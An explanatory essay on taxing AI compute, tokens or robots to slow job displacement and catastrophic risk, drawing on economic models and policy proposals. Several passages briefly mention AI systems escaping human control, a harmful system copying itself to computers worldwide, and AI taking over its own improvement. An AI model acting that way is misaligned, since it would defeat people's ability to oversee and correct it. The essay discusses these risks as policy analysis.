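# Taxes as a Brake on Powerful Technologies, and the International Agreement They Need

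## What it means to use a tax as a brake

A tax on a technology makes it more expensive to build or use, so people build or use less of it. Governments mostly tax things to raise money and accept the drop in use as a side effect. But a government that wants a technology to arrive or spread more slowly can make that drop the purpose of the tax. In 2026, economists, politicians and technology executives argued over whether to slow artificial intelligence (AI) this way, by taxing the computing that AI systems use, the text they process or the robots they control.

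Someone can oppose such a tax and still agree that it would act as a brake. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, grants that taxing computing would slow automation, but he questions whether that is sensible.

### How a price rise becomes a slowdown

Suppose a company charges $10 per million tokens for the use of an AI model. A token is a piece of text, such as a short word, part of a longer one or a punctuation mark. Customers buy 1 billion tokens a day. The government then adds a tax of $2 per million tokens, and the company passes all of it on to customers, so the price rises by 20 per cent. How much use falls depends on the elasticity, which is the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by one per cent.

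| Elasticity | Fall in use | Tokens sold per day (millions) | Tax revenue per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 5% | 950 | $1,900 |
| 1 | 20% | 800 | $1,600 |
| 2 | 40% | 600 | $1,200 |

(Multiplying like this is accurate for small price changes and rough for one this large. Customers whose elasticity stayed at 2 all the way up would cut back by about 31 per cent, not 40.)

Demand elasticity is low when the technology is worth far more to the buyer than it costs. An employer who replaces a $50,000 salary with $5,000 worth of tokens saves $45,000 a year. A 20 per cent tax on the tokens reduces the saving to $44,000, so the employer will probably still make the switch.

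How a tax's burden is divided between buyers and sellers, which economists call its incidence, depends on which side can more easily cut back its trade, not on who sends the money to the tax office. In a competitive market the buyers' share is roughly s/(s + d), where d is the elasticity of demand and s is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which sellers cut output when the price they receive falls by one per cent. If d = 1 and s = 3, buyers bear three quarters of the $2 tax and pay $11.50, the company keeps $9.50, and sales fall by 15 per cent instead of the 20 per cent in the table.

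Now suppose that the data centres are already built and their chips have no better use. The company would rather sell at $8 than leave the chips idle, so s is close to zero. It absorbs the whole tax, customers see no change in price, and use does not fall. The tax still lowers the return on the next data centre, so it slows building first and use only later.

Moving the legal duty to pay from the company to its customers would change none of these figures, which is a reason to be wary of promises about who will pay. Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California, proposed charging large AI companies a fraction of a cent for each unit of data they process. His campaign said the charge would apply to large-scale corporate use and not to consumers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). A legislature can decide who files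 the return, but companies that use AI to make other things can raise their prices. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, written for the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, Gordon and Patel point out that the cost of a token tax can spread across the economy this way.

The $2 charge is a per-unit tax, which stays the same whatever the price, whereas a percentage tax is a share of the price. At a price of $10, a 20 per cent tax is also $2. If competition halves the price to $5, the percentage tax falls to $1, while the per-unit tax stays at $2 and now adds 40 per cent to the price. The choice between them therefore matters a good deal for a technology whose price falls quickly.

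### Compute, tokens and the two things a government might slow

In this example, tokens are the tax base, the thing or activity that the government taxes. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists many others, including data centres' electricity and water, imported chips, company revenue and robotaxis.

Compute means the computing work that goes into AI, or the hardware that does it. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. AI companies use compute to train models and to run them. In training, computers process enormous quantities of data and adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. The trained model then runs each time someone gives it text and gets a reply. A compute tax can fall on training, running or both, while a token tax falls only on running. The National Law Review describes a token tax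 as a levy on the token costs that a provider bills, and says it should be fairly simple to introduce because providers already count the tokens that customers send and models produce.

A token tax is hard to apply to open-weight models. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run a copy. People who do so on their own machines still need chips, but they receive no bill to which a government could add the tax.

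A government might want to slow development, which is the making of more capable systems, or diffusion, which is the spread of existing systems among users, firms and countries. Roughly, a tax on training systems slows development and a tax on running them slows diffusion. If a tax on the compute in large training runs led a company to delay its next model by six months, development would slow while customers kept using the current model. A charge on every robot that a warehouse installs would slow diffusion, because fewer warehouses would buy robots this year, even though the robots on sale would be as good as ever. But companies pay for training partly out of what they earn from older models, so a tax on running them also takes some money away from development.

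Both kinds of slowing have happened to other technologies. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists technologies that she guesses are valuable and whose research or uptake seems to her drastically slower than it could be because of concerns about safety or ethics. The list includes nuclear energy, human cloning and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that she says causes some 500,000 deaths a year. She writes that the US drug regulator barred human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. She cites bans, trial rules, research guidelines and stigma as brakes, but no taxes.

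### Taxes, fines, licences and bans

A taxed activity stays legal, and whoever wants to do it decides whether it is worth the money. A company that expects a training run to be worth more than its cost plus the tax does nothing wrong by going ahead. A fine may take the same amount, but it is a punishment for breaking a rule, and a company that pays the fine and carries on is still breaking that rule.

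A licence requires an actor to get someone else's permission first. Joe Carlsmith favours something close to this for dangerous AI development. He works at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, but writes for himself. He thinks it reasonable for the law to forbid a company to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards. Under a ban, nobody can give permission. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Center for AI Safety reported that the letter had more than 50,000 signatures.

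A government can tax a technology and also ban some uses of it. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said in 2017 that taxing automation was better than banning parts of it, but by August 2026 he wanted some of each. Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) describes his essay proposing "Human Reserved" work. Some jobs would be reserved for people permanently, and others would be protected temporarily for the sake of workers who cannot realistically change occupation, such as factory hands late in their careers. He also recommended a tax on AI tokens and robots in the essay.

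A tax meant to slow something is harder to separate from a tax meant to raise revenue, because any tax can do some of both. In the table above, the tax that cuts use the most raises the least. Gordon and Patel find this conflict in the leading proposals for taxing AI, where a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base and one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow anything. A government that wants revenue therefore looks to tax something people won't give up, or to tax profits. A tax on true windfall profits would be a poor brake because, as Gordon and Patel note, it leaves the underlying investment intact and so would not discourage the use of AI.

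Many of the governments considering AI taxes want revenue. To explain why a shift of income from wages to profits alarms finance ministries, Bloomberg Government cites Congressional Budget Office projections that the US government will collect $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes and $404 billion in corporate taxes in 2026. Other advocates want both revenue and delay. The US congressman Greg Casar calls for an AI tax to slow job losses and pay for a jobs programme. The more the tax slowed job losses, the less money it would raise for the programme, though fewer people would need help.

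### Two reasons for wanting more time

People who want AI to slow down want the time for different things, and the difference bears on what a government should tax.

One reason to slow a technology with a tax is to give workers time to adjust. If an occupation shrinks over twenty years, much of the change can happen through retirement and young people choosing other work, but if it shrinks as much in two, many workers have to find new jobs at the same time as their neighbours. *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 71 per cent of American adults expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next two decades, up from 64 per cent in 2024. According to NDTV Profit's *Tax AI Token Use, Reward Training*, Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, has proposed taxing companies' use of AI computing and rewarding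 those that retrain their staff, so that employers fit AI to the workforce they already have.

The other motive is to manage the risk of catastrophe from AI systems that escape human control, or from people who use them to mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Carlsmith argues that safety work takes time, and that if developers build each generation of systems before they know how to make it safe, they may lose control of one that can destroy humanity. He expects AI systems to do much of the safety research eventually, but they will also need time to do it. He also lists ways restraint could backfire, such as handing the lead to authoritarian states, concentrating power in whoever enforces the restraint, or letting unused progress pile up until it arrives all at once.

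Job losses come from the diffusion of AI, and existing models might cause many of them without further development. The danger of losing control comes mostly from systems that nobody has built yet, so a tax that kept AI out of call centres would do little to reduce it. Partial success also helps more with job losses. A tax that persuades half of all employers to wait gives roughly half of the affected workers more time, but if all but one of the leading AI developers wait, the remaining one may still pay the tax and build the dangerous system. Carlsmith thinks that even limited or temporary success in restraining developers could make a significant difference, but a tax is better suited to slowing job losses, the purpose for which it was first proposed.

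### From the robot tax to the compute tax

*Bill Gates: This is why we should tax robots* (Delaney, 2017) is the transcript of an interview Gates gave to the news site Quartz in February 2017. Gates said that a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays income tax and social security tax, and that a robot that takes over the work should be taxed at a similar level. When the interviewer asked about the effect on innovation, he did not deny that there would be one. He said societies should be willing to raise the tax and "even slow down the speed of that adoption somewhat" to find out which communities were hit hard and which retraining programmes worked. He thought this was urgent because machines would become good enough at warehouse work, driving and cleaning at about the same time. European Union legislators had just rejected a similar proposal, on 16 February.

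Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, replied within weeks in *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical* (Summers, 2017). He saw no reason to single out robots when boarding-pass kiosks, word processors and even vaccines also eliminate jobs, and he doubted that tax authorities could tell labour-saving machines from those that make labour more productive. He added that innovators capture only a small part of the benefit of what they invent, which is as much a reason to subsidise their machines as to tax them. He thought his most fundamental point was about the size of the economy. If 50 people can build robots that do the work of 100, a high enough tax would prevent the robots from being built, whereas society could have the extra output and use ordinary taxes and transfers to protect the displaced workers. He also warned that, in an open world, such a tax would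 tend to drive production abroad.

The argument about the 50 people is strong against a tax that stops robots for good, but Gates had asked for a delay, which would lose only the output of the years of delay. Whether that is too much depends on whether retraining and transfers would reach workers fast enough without the delay, which neither of them could show in 2017. Pringle reports Gates adding in August 2026 that his critics overlook what work is worth to people beyond their wages, and that a society made richer by innovation can accept a little inefficiency to keep them employed. Gates also wanted the tax narrow enough to spare uses such as cheaper medicine and education.

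By then the debate had moved from robots to compute. Anton Korinek, an economist who studies AI, said in May that six months earlier a compute tax had come up only in very select circles, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026), which cited a Wall Street Journal report. One version would charge the companies that operate data centres, and another would charge businesses and consumers for the tokens they use. The idea's most eminent supporter was Simon Johnson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics and believes that AI puts good jobs at risk, as PropertyCasualty360 (2026) reported. The Cato Institute (2026), which opposes the tax, quotes him calling it "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation." Here Johnson supports the tax as a way to slow automation and doesn't mention revenue, though he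 suggests considering it rather than recommending it.

Taxing compute avoids part of Summers's objection about definitions, because officials need not decide what a robot is or whether a given machine replaces labour or assists it. But the tax falls on all uses of computing. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist, complained in the same newspaper report that more expensive computing would also slow drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, where AI already helps. He also feared that heavy taxation would push AI development out of the United States. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford preferred to start with the existing tax code. According to PYMNTS, he said that a company currently pays less tax in total if it replaces its workers with machines. Ending that advantage would remove an incentive to automate without adding a new tax on computing.

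ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank on technology policy, rejects the aim of slowing automation. It expects automation to lower prices and raise demand until the economy needs more workers, and it would rather focus on training and better unemployment insurance. If ITIF is right about employment in the long run, a brake might still be useful during the transition, since new jobs can take years to appear and may appear somewhere else. But the case for a brake would be weaker, and it would need evidence that the transition is too fast for ordinary help such as training and unemployment insurance.

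### Calls to slow AI that are not calls for a tax

While economists argued over jobs, employees of the leading AI companies asked for a way to slow development on safety grounds. On 28 July 2026 they published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories; a few days later Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories in all. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research that AI systems increasingly do themselves. These tools would give governments a brake to use if they came to need one, but the signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown or a tax.

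*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, went further. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each leading company, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. The principles do not include a tax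 either.

Amodei had earlier proposed a token tax, which Bloomberg Government counts among the levies meant to make up for lost jobs. But he proposed inspectors and speed limits, rather than a tax, for the danger he thinks could be catastrophic.

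## When a tax on a new technology is justified

Economists usually justify taxing an activity by arguing that it harms people who have no say in it. A factory owner who pours waste into a river saves the cost of treating it, and the fishermen downstream lose part of their catch. If the government charges the owner the amount the fishermen lose, the owner will keep pouring only if the factory's goods are worth more than the fish. This is a corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax after the economist Arthur Pigou, who wrote about such taxes in 1920.

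To justify taxing a technology so that it spreads more slowly, a government needs five premises:

1. Part of the harm falls on people other than those who build or adopt the technology.
2. Faster adoption makes the harm greater.
3. A delay lets people learn about the harm or prepare for it.
4. The tax costs less than the harm it avoids.
5. The government can set the rate tolerably well.

An ordinary pollution tax can be justified without the premises about speed and delay. If a data centre drains a town's wells, a tax on its water use may be right, but the wells will run just as low if it opens in 2029 instead of 2027. A tax meant to slow a technology is useful only if going slower reduces the harm or gives people time to deal with it.

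### A gain of 10 and a possible loss of 100

Suppose a firm can gain $10 million this year by adopting a new technology that has a 20 per cent chance of causing $100 million of damage. The firm would bear $30 million of the damage itself, through lawsuits and lost customers, and other people would bear the remaining $70 million.

| Who is counting ($ million) | Gain | Expected damage borne | Tax | Expected result |
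| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The firm, without a tax | 10 | 6 | 0 | +4 |
| Society | 10 | 20 | – | −10 |
| The firm, with the corrective tax | 10 | 6 | 14 | −10 |

Without a tax, the firm adopts the technology even though society should expect to lose from it. The corrective tax equals the expected harm to other people, which is 20 per cent of $70 million, or $14 million. If the firm has to pay that tax, it faces the same expected loss as society and keeps the old technology. A firm that stood to gain $25 million would pay the tax and adopt the new technology, and society would expect to be $5 million better off.

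*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) names several ways AI can harm other people: environmental pressure on local communities, the displacement of workers and creative professionals, and systemic risks from rapid development of the most advanced systems. But a new technology can also benefit people who pay nothing for it, which was one of Summers's reasons for opposing a robot tax. If the firm's customers and imitators would gain another $12 million from its adoption, society should expect to gain $2 million overall, and a $14 million tax would prevent that gain. The right tax would then be $14 million minus $12 million, or $2 million.

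So Summers's point is a reason for a lower tax, or for a subsidy where the benefits to others exceed the expected harm. It is weaker when the harm is permanent, because delaying the technology gives up its benefits only during the delay.

### When a lost job counts as harm to others

Job losses alone do not justify a corrective tax. When a bank replaces its tellers with cash machines, the tellers lose, but customers get cheaper banking or shareholders get higher profits. If those gains are larger than the tellers' losses, the government can tax the winners and compensate the losers, which is roughly what Summers recommended. Anyone who wants to tax the machines has to explain what this argument leaves out.

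*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that a firm's layoffs harm other firms. Workers are also customers, so a firm that dismisses them reduces spending on its whole industry's products. The firm keeps all the savings on wages but bears only its share of the lost sales, and its rivals bear the rest.

Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and the two economists' illustrative values apply. AI does the same work for 30 per cent of the wage, or $15,000, so the employer saves $35,000 before the cost of fitting AI into the business. New work and benefits replace 30 per cent of the worker's income, which leaves a loss of $35,000. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so the industry's sales fall by $17,500. If seven equal firms share the market, the employer loses $2,500 of those sales and its six rivals lose $15,000. The corrective tax is therefore $15,000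 for each job the employer automates.

In general, the tax is m × (1 − r) × w × (1 − 1/N), where w is the wage, m is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products, r is the share of their lost income that new jobs or benefits replace, and N is the number of firms. With very many firms, the tax approaches 35 per cent of the wage. Without it, those firms automate twice as many tasks as would maximise their combined profits. They would all earn more if they all automated less, but each firm earns more by automating, no matter what the others do, so a voluntary agreement would not last. A monopolist would need no tax because it would bear the whole fall in sales.

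Two popular alternatives do not help in this model. A proportional tax on profits does not change how much firms automate, because the most profitable level of automation is the same before and after the tax. A universal basic income supports everyone's spending, but each firm still has the same reason to automate the next task. Spending the revenue from the automation tax on retraining does help. If retraining let displaced workers recover 65 per cent of their income instead of 30 per cent, the tax would fall by half.

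The model depends heavily on what happens to the money firms save. In the basic version, owners spend none of their extra profit on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the problem shrinks when owners spend some of it there. The model has only one industry. If the money went to restaurants or housebuilders instead, those businesses would hire people, offsetting the demand lost in the first industry. The model also has no central bank that could cut interest rates when spending fell. The 35 per cent figure illustrates the mechanism, and governments should not treat it as an estimate.

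Beraja and Zorzi instead locate the harm in the labour market. According to the summary in *The AI Layoff Trap*, they show that firms automate too much when displaced workers cannot borrow while they move to other work. A bookkeeper who could become a nurse may need two years of training, and if no bank will lend her the money to live on, she may have to take the first job available. Her old employer does not consider that loss when deciding whether to automate. This argument does not depend on competition, so it applies even if there is only one firm. It also suggests a more direct remedy than a tax, which is to lend or give displaced workers the money. A tax on automation is more useful if the government can't get that help to enough of them in time.

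### Why speed matters to workers

Job displacement is the clearest example of harm that grows with the pace of adoption, because workers find it harder to change occupation late in their careers. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, model an economy in which automation becomes steadily cheaper and young people choose which skills to learn. They find that cheaper automation can greatly increase income inequality under the current US tax system. In their model, the best policy is to tax robots until today's routine workers, who can no longer move to non-routine jobs, have retired, and then remove the tax.

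The tax ends because the next generation knows about robots when it chooses an occupation. A permanent tax would support wages in jobs that young people ought to avoid. The result supports using a tax as a brake, since it justifies slowing a technology only for about the length of a working life. It also supports the premise about speed, because the government would have no reason to tax robots if they became cheap only after today's routine workers had retired.

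Even when such a tax is justified, it may be small. MIT's news article *Should we tax robots?* summarises research by the economists Costinot and Werning, who calculated that, given current US income taxes, a robot tax to reduce inequality should be 1 to 3.7 per cent of a robot's value. Werning said that they had started with "all the potential ingredients for this to be a big tax". The corresponding tax on trade, which also lowers some workers' wages, is 0.03 to 0.11 per cent.

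The tax in *The AI Layoff Trap* is far larger. In the example with very many firms, it adds $17,500 to AI work that costs $15,000, which more than doubles the price. The taxes differ partly because one is meant to reduce inequality and the other to protect firms' sales. Costinot and Werning's figures are a better guide to rates, because they were trying to calculate a realistic tax, while the figures in *The AI Layoff Trap* only illustrate a mechanism. But Costinot and Werning's figures are for robots, and AI may affect many more jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite an estimate that about 80 per cent of US workers hold jobs in which language models could take over some tasks. If AI increases inequality much more than robots do, the tax that corrects for it could be larger too, and Werning said that the low rate was the result "for now". A tax of a few per cent would not delay adoption for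 long, as the next section explains.

### What society learns by waiting

The possibility of a catastrophe gives a government a different reason to slow adoption, which is to find out whether the danger is real before too much depends on the technology. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model this reason in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, every sector can use either an old technology or a new one. The new technology improves faster, so its advantage widens each year. It might also turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and society learns about this danger over time.

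Nobody knows whether or when a disaster will come. After one happens, sectors return to the old technology if they can, but some cannot. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. The sectors that cannot switch back continue to suffer damage, and the more capable the technology has become, the greater the damage.

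As years pass without a disaster, society learns that one is less likely to come. In one numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The chance that one is still to come falls to about 13 per cent after ten years without a disaster, about 8 per cent after twenty, and about 3 per cent after forty.

A sector should switch to the new technology when the extra output this year is worth more than the expected loss from a disaster that arrives this year and leaves the sector unable to switch back. Sectors that could do little damage should therefore switch first. More dangerous sectors should follow as the risk recedes and the benefits grow, so adoption should start slowly and then speed up.

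Firms make the same calculation, except that they count only the damage they would bear themselves. They therefore switch too early. The tax that corrects this is p × a × s × (D − d), where

- p is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all,
- a is the chance that it arrives this year if it is coming,
- s is the chance that the sector will be unable to switch back,
- D is the lasting damage to society, and d is the part of it that the firm bears.

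The same formula applies to the firm that could lose $100 million. In that case, the three probabilities combine into a single 20 per cent, D is $100 million, and d is $30 million.

The tax can be very high. Suppose the damage in one sector would be four times its output every year, and firms would bear half of it. If the technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, the formula gives a first-year tax of about 71 per cent of the sector's output, which few firms would pay. The tax falls to about 30 per cent after twenty years without such damage, and to about 12 per cent after forty. In money terms, the tax eventually disappears only if society learns about the danger faster than the technology improves, because a more capable technology could do more damage.

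The same reasoning implies, to the two economists' surprise, that a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly when possible damages are large. In their example, full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent. Faster improvement makes a disaster worse. It also pushes more of the benefits into the far future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of the total.

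These long delays depend heavily on the paper's assumptions. Acemoglu and Lensman start the new technology at the same quality as the old one, so there is no loss from waiting at first. At the slower rate of improvement, no sector switches for about 18 years under their formula. If an AI system could already save a hospital money, waiting would cost the hospital those savings from the first day. They also assume that damage in every sector would be at least as large as the sector's output, and that a firm receives all the benefits of its adoption, which leaves out Summers's point about benefits to other people. They warn readers to treat the conclusions with caution. The paper's lasting contribution is its argument that uncertainty about an irreversible harm is a reason to go slowly, even for a government that is not especially afraid of risk.

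### Learning from use

In the model, society learns at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology. Many people in the AI industry think this is wrong. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in an interview that the risks are real but "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) quotes him and cites the economist Joshua Gans, who argues that learning from use may justify faster adoption as long as adoption remains reversible.

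The two sides differ on the condition about reversibility. A city that can turn off an AI system for traffic lights after a bad month loses little by trying it and learns something. But if a harmful system has copied itself to computers around the world, people may have no way to use what they have learned. A tax is therefore easier to justify for uses that would be hard to abandon.

Learning by waiting poses a further problem for the people who most fear a loss of control. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the new technology improves at the same rate even if nobody uses it, so their tax slows only its adoption. If a tax did slow development, ten years without a disaster would be little evidence about systems that nobody had built yet. Delay would have to help by giving people time to prepare instead, for example with the alignment research for which Dario Amodei wants an extra year or two.

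Electricity spread slowly, which gave governments time to prepare for its dangers. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles recall that it caused electrocutions and fires, and that the industry's early attempts to regulate itself were not enough. Governments then introduced electrical codes, equipment certification and licences for electricians. Time alone did not make electricity safe, since public pressure led to these rules. A government that taxes AI to gain time also has to use that time to prepare.

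### What it costs to tax the tools of production

A tax does damage of its own when it stops people from using a technology that would have been worth its cost, because they then do the work in a more expensive way or not at all. The money the government collects is not part of this damage, because someone else can spend it.

In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed why governments that need revenue should generally avoid taxing the inputs that firms use in production. Suppose a firm can have a job done by AI for $90 or by a person for $100. A 20 per cent tax on AI raises its price to $108, so the firm hires the person. The job now uses $10 more of society's resources, and the tax raises nothing. The government could have taxed the finished product instead and left the firm to choose the cheaper method.

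In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood apply this result to proposals for taxing AI. They would avoid raising money from the normal return on computing hardware or robots used in production as long as people remain the main consumers. They would tax AI services when consumers buy them but not when businesses do. In their view, taxes on hardware and robots become important in a later economy where AI systems own most of the capital and use its output for their own purposes.

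Their argument concerns revenue. In a note, they set aside taxes that change behaviour, including those that make AI developers pay for harm to others. Elsewhere, they list taxing such harms among the basic lessons of tax theory. If the AI in the example also did $15 of harm to others, its full cost would be $105, and society would save $5 if the firm hired the person instead. A $15 tax on the AI would lead the firm to do so.

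The design of the tax therefore depends on its purpose. A token tax that exempted businesses would do almost nothing to slow job losses, because businesses are the ones replacing workers. A government that wants to slow job losses has to tax AI in production and accept the loss of efficiency that Diamond and Mirrlees describe, unless it has good evidence of harm. Korinek and Lockwood report one argument for accepting the loss, from work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. That work finds that when it is costly to redistribute income, a government should discourage technologies that replace labour and encourage those that make workers more productive, but that this stops helping once labour has lost most of its value.

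The Cato Institute also objects that taxes on inputs build up along the supply chain, so a product made in five stages can carry more hidden tax than a similar product made in two. That is a good reason to charge a corrective tax once, as close to the harm as possible. Cato's other objection is that taxes on capital reduce investment and, over time, lower productivity and wages, because workers need newer and better tools. Whether this holds for AI depends on whether a given system helps workers or replaces them, and the same chip can be used for both.

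How much a tax costs the economy also depends on the existing tax system. Korinek and Lockwood point out that US firms can often deduct the cost of equipment faster than it wears out, and can also deduct the interest on the loan that paid for it. Together these deductions can push the effective tax rate on an investment below zero, so that the tax system subsidizes the investment. A subsidized firm may buy machines that cost more than the work they save. The first part of any tax on AI hardware would only cancel this subsidy, and it could make the economy more efficient even if AI harmed nobody. A government could get the same benefit by ending the deductions, as Erik Brynjolfsson's proposal to start with the existing tax code implies.

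### One rate for every sector

Harm varies widely between uses of AI, so a single tax rate can stop a beneficial use while a harmful one continues. Suppose a hospital and a social media company can each gain $10 million from AI, and each faces a 20 per cent chance of causing damage. The hospital would cause $40 million in damage and bear $35 million of it, because patients would sue. The social media company would cause $100 million in damage, mostly to public debate, and bear only $5 million.

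| $ million | Society's expected result | Firm's expected result | Corrective tax | Firm's result with a uniform tax of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital | +2 | +3 | 1 | −2 |
| Social media company | −10 | +9 | 19 | +4 |

The uniform tax stops the hospital, which should adopt the technology, but lets the social media company adopt it when it shouldn't. Any uniform tax high enough to stop the company would also stop the hospital. Acemoglu and Lensman prove more generally that a uniform tax can delay adoption but can't change the order in which sectors adopt, because the firms that bear the least damage always adopt first. Such a tax can produce the best outcome only if the sectors that are most dangerous to society are also the most dangerous to their own firms.

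A separate tax for each sector would solve the problem, but the government would need to know the possible damage in each one. When it cannot set separate taxes, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting the less dangerous sectors adopt the new technology freely and keeping it out of the others until it has proved fairly safe. They show that some version of this rule always improves on doing nothing, and that it works better together with a tax. The rule requires less precise information than separate taxes, because officials only have to decide in which sectors the possible damage exceeds a threshold. Even this may be hard for a general-purpose model, because its developer often can't know whether a customer is a hospital or a propagandist.

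### Developers who think the risk is small

A corrective tax works by changing what a company expects to earn, so its effect depends on what the company believes. Guerreiro and his co-authors consider a developer who is more confident than the rest of society that an AI system is safe. Suppose the earlier firm, with its gain of $10 million, puts the chance of damage at 5 per cent while the regulator puts it at 20 per cent.

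The regulator could wait and make the firm pay for all the damage if it occurs. The firm would then expect to lose 5 per cent of $100 million, or $5 million, and it would still adopt. A tax in advance works better, because the firm has to pay it whatever it believes. But $14 million is no longer enough in every case. A firm with a gain of $17 million would expect the damage to itself to cost only $1.5 million, so after the tax it would still expect to make $1.5 million, while society would expect to lose $3 million. The regulator would have to raise the tax to $18.5 million to allow for the firm's optimism. It can't see how optimistic the firm is, and if it asks, the firm can get a lower tax by pretending to be worried.

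Limits on liability further weaken charges imposed after harm has occurred. A company cannot pay for damage worth more than everything it owns, so it has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs twice its assets or a hundred times. A tax that it pays in advance avoids part of this problem.

In the model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, testing a system before deciding whether to approve it works better than any simple tax per user. The regulator first decides whether the system needs a trial and how many people may take part. After the trial, it either approves the system for everyone or orders the developer to withdraw it. The developer's private opinion no longer matters much, because the regulator sets the limits directly. Guerreiro and colleagues note that financial regulators already do something similar. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority created a scheme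 that lets firms test new products on limited groups of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since followed. Pilot programmes for self-driving cars work similarly.

The model is somewhat biased toward approval because it assumes that all users get the same benefit from AI, so the right decision after the trial is always to let either everyone or nobody use it. A tax is more useful when some uses are worth far more than others, since it lets the valuable ones continue without an official having to identify them. Approval also requires the regulator to judge how dangerous a system is, and a regulator that misjudges this will make bad decisions with either approval or a tax. But where a single release could be disastrous, the case for requiring approval seems stronger than the case for a tax. A later section compares taxes with caps, which avoid some of the same difficulties.

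### How wrong the rate can be

A tax can be useful even if its rate is not exactly right. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, the loss from excessive automation grows with the square of the gap between the actual and ideal amounts of automation. A tax at half the correct rate therefore removes three quarters of the loss, as does a tax 50% above the correct rate. A tax at twice the correct rate does as much harm as having no tax, and a higher one does more.

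A government taxing the displacement of workers might stay within this range by starting with a low rate and raising it as evidence comes in. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that a tax authority can require firms to report what they automate and can check payroll and purchasing records. The authority would still need to distinguish automation from ordinary changes in staffing, and a firm that grew with the help of AI might never dismiss anyone.

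Nobody can claim to know the right tax rate for catastrophic risk to within a factor of two. A regulator who puts the chance of a disaster at 20 per cent would charge the firm in the example $14 million, while one who puts it at 2 per cent would charge $1.4 million. Even winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, disagree about the dangers of AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about them, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have dismissed such fears as overblown. Acemoglu and Lensman find that any chance of very large damage lengthens the best delay, even if the expected damage is small. That favours a high rate, but a high rate may stop nearly everyone, which would in effect be a ban.

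### If AI raises wages

The argument about workers fails if AI makes them better off. The formula in *The AI Layoff Trap* allows for this. If displaced workers moved to jobs that paid 20 per cent more, the industry would gain sales from each move, and its firms would automate too little. With very many firms and a wage of $50,000, the corrective tax would become a subsidy of $5,000 for each job automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think a tax is more likely to be right at first, because displaced workers have suffered large and lasting losses of earnings in the past, but they accept that earlier technologies often led to higher wages eventually.

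A government that cannot tell whether AI will replace labour or assist it could make the tax depend on which happens. In *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, Choi and Connell extend a standard model of automation and find that any fixed policy is fragile. A tax designed for AI that replaces labour causes large losses if AI assists it, and a policy designed for AI that assists labour does badly if AI replaces it. They propose taxing automation when real wages fall and subsidising it when real wages rise. Of the policies they compare, only this one improves welfare in both cases.

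To put the rule into practice, Choi and Connell would have Congress first tax capital and labour equally, then introduce a national sales tax on AI use, with a rate that could go below zero. An independent body would tie the rate to the unemployment that AI causes or to changes in real wages. Choi and Connell believe that both supporters and opponents of faster AI should be willing to commit to this in advance, since each side expects the evidence to prove it right.

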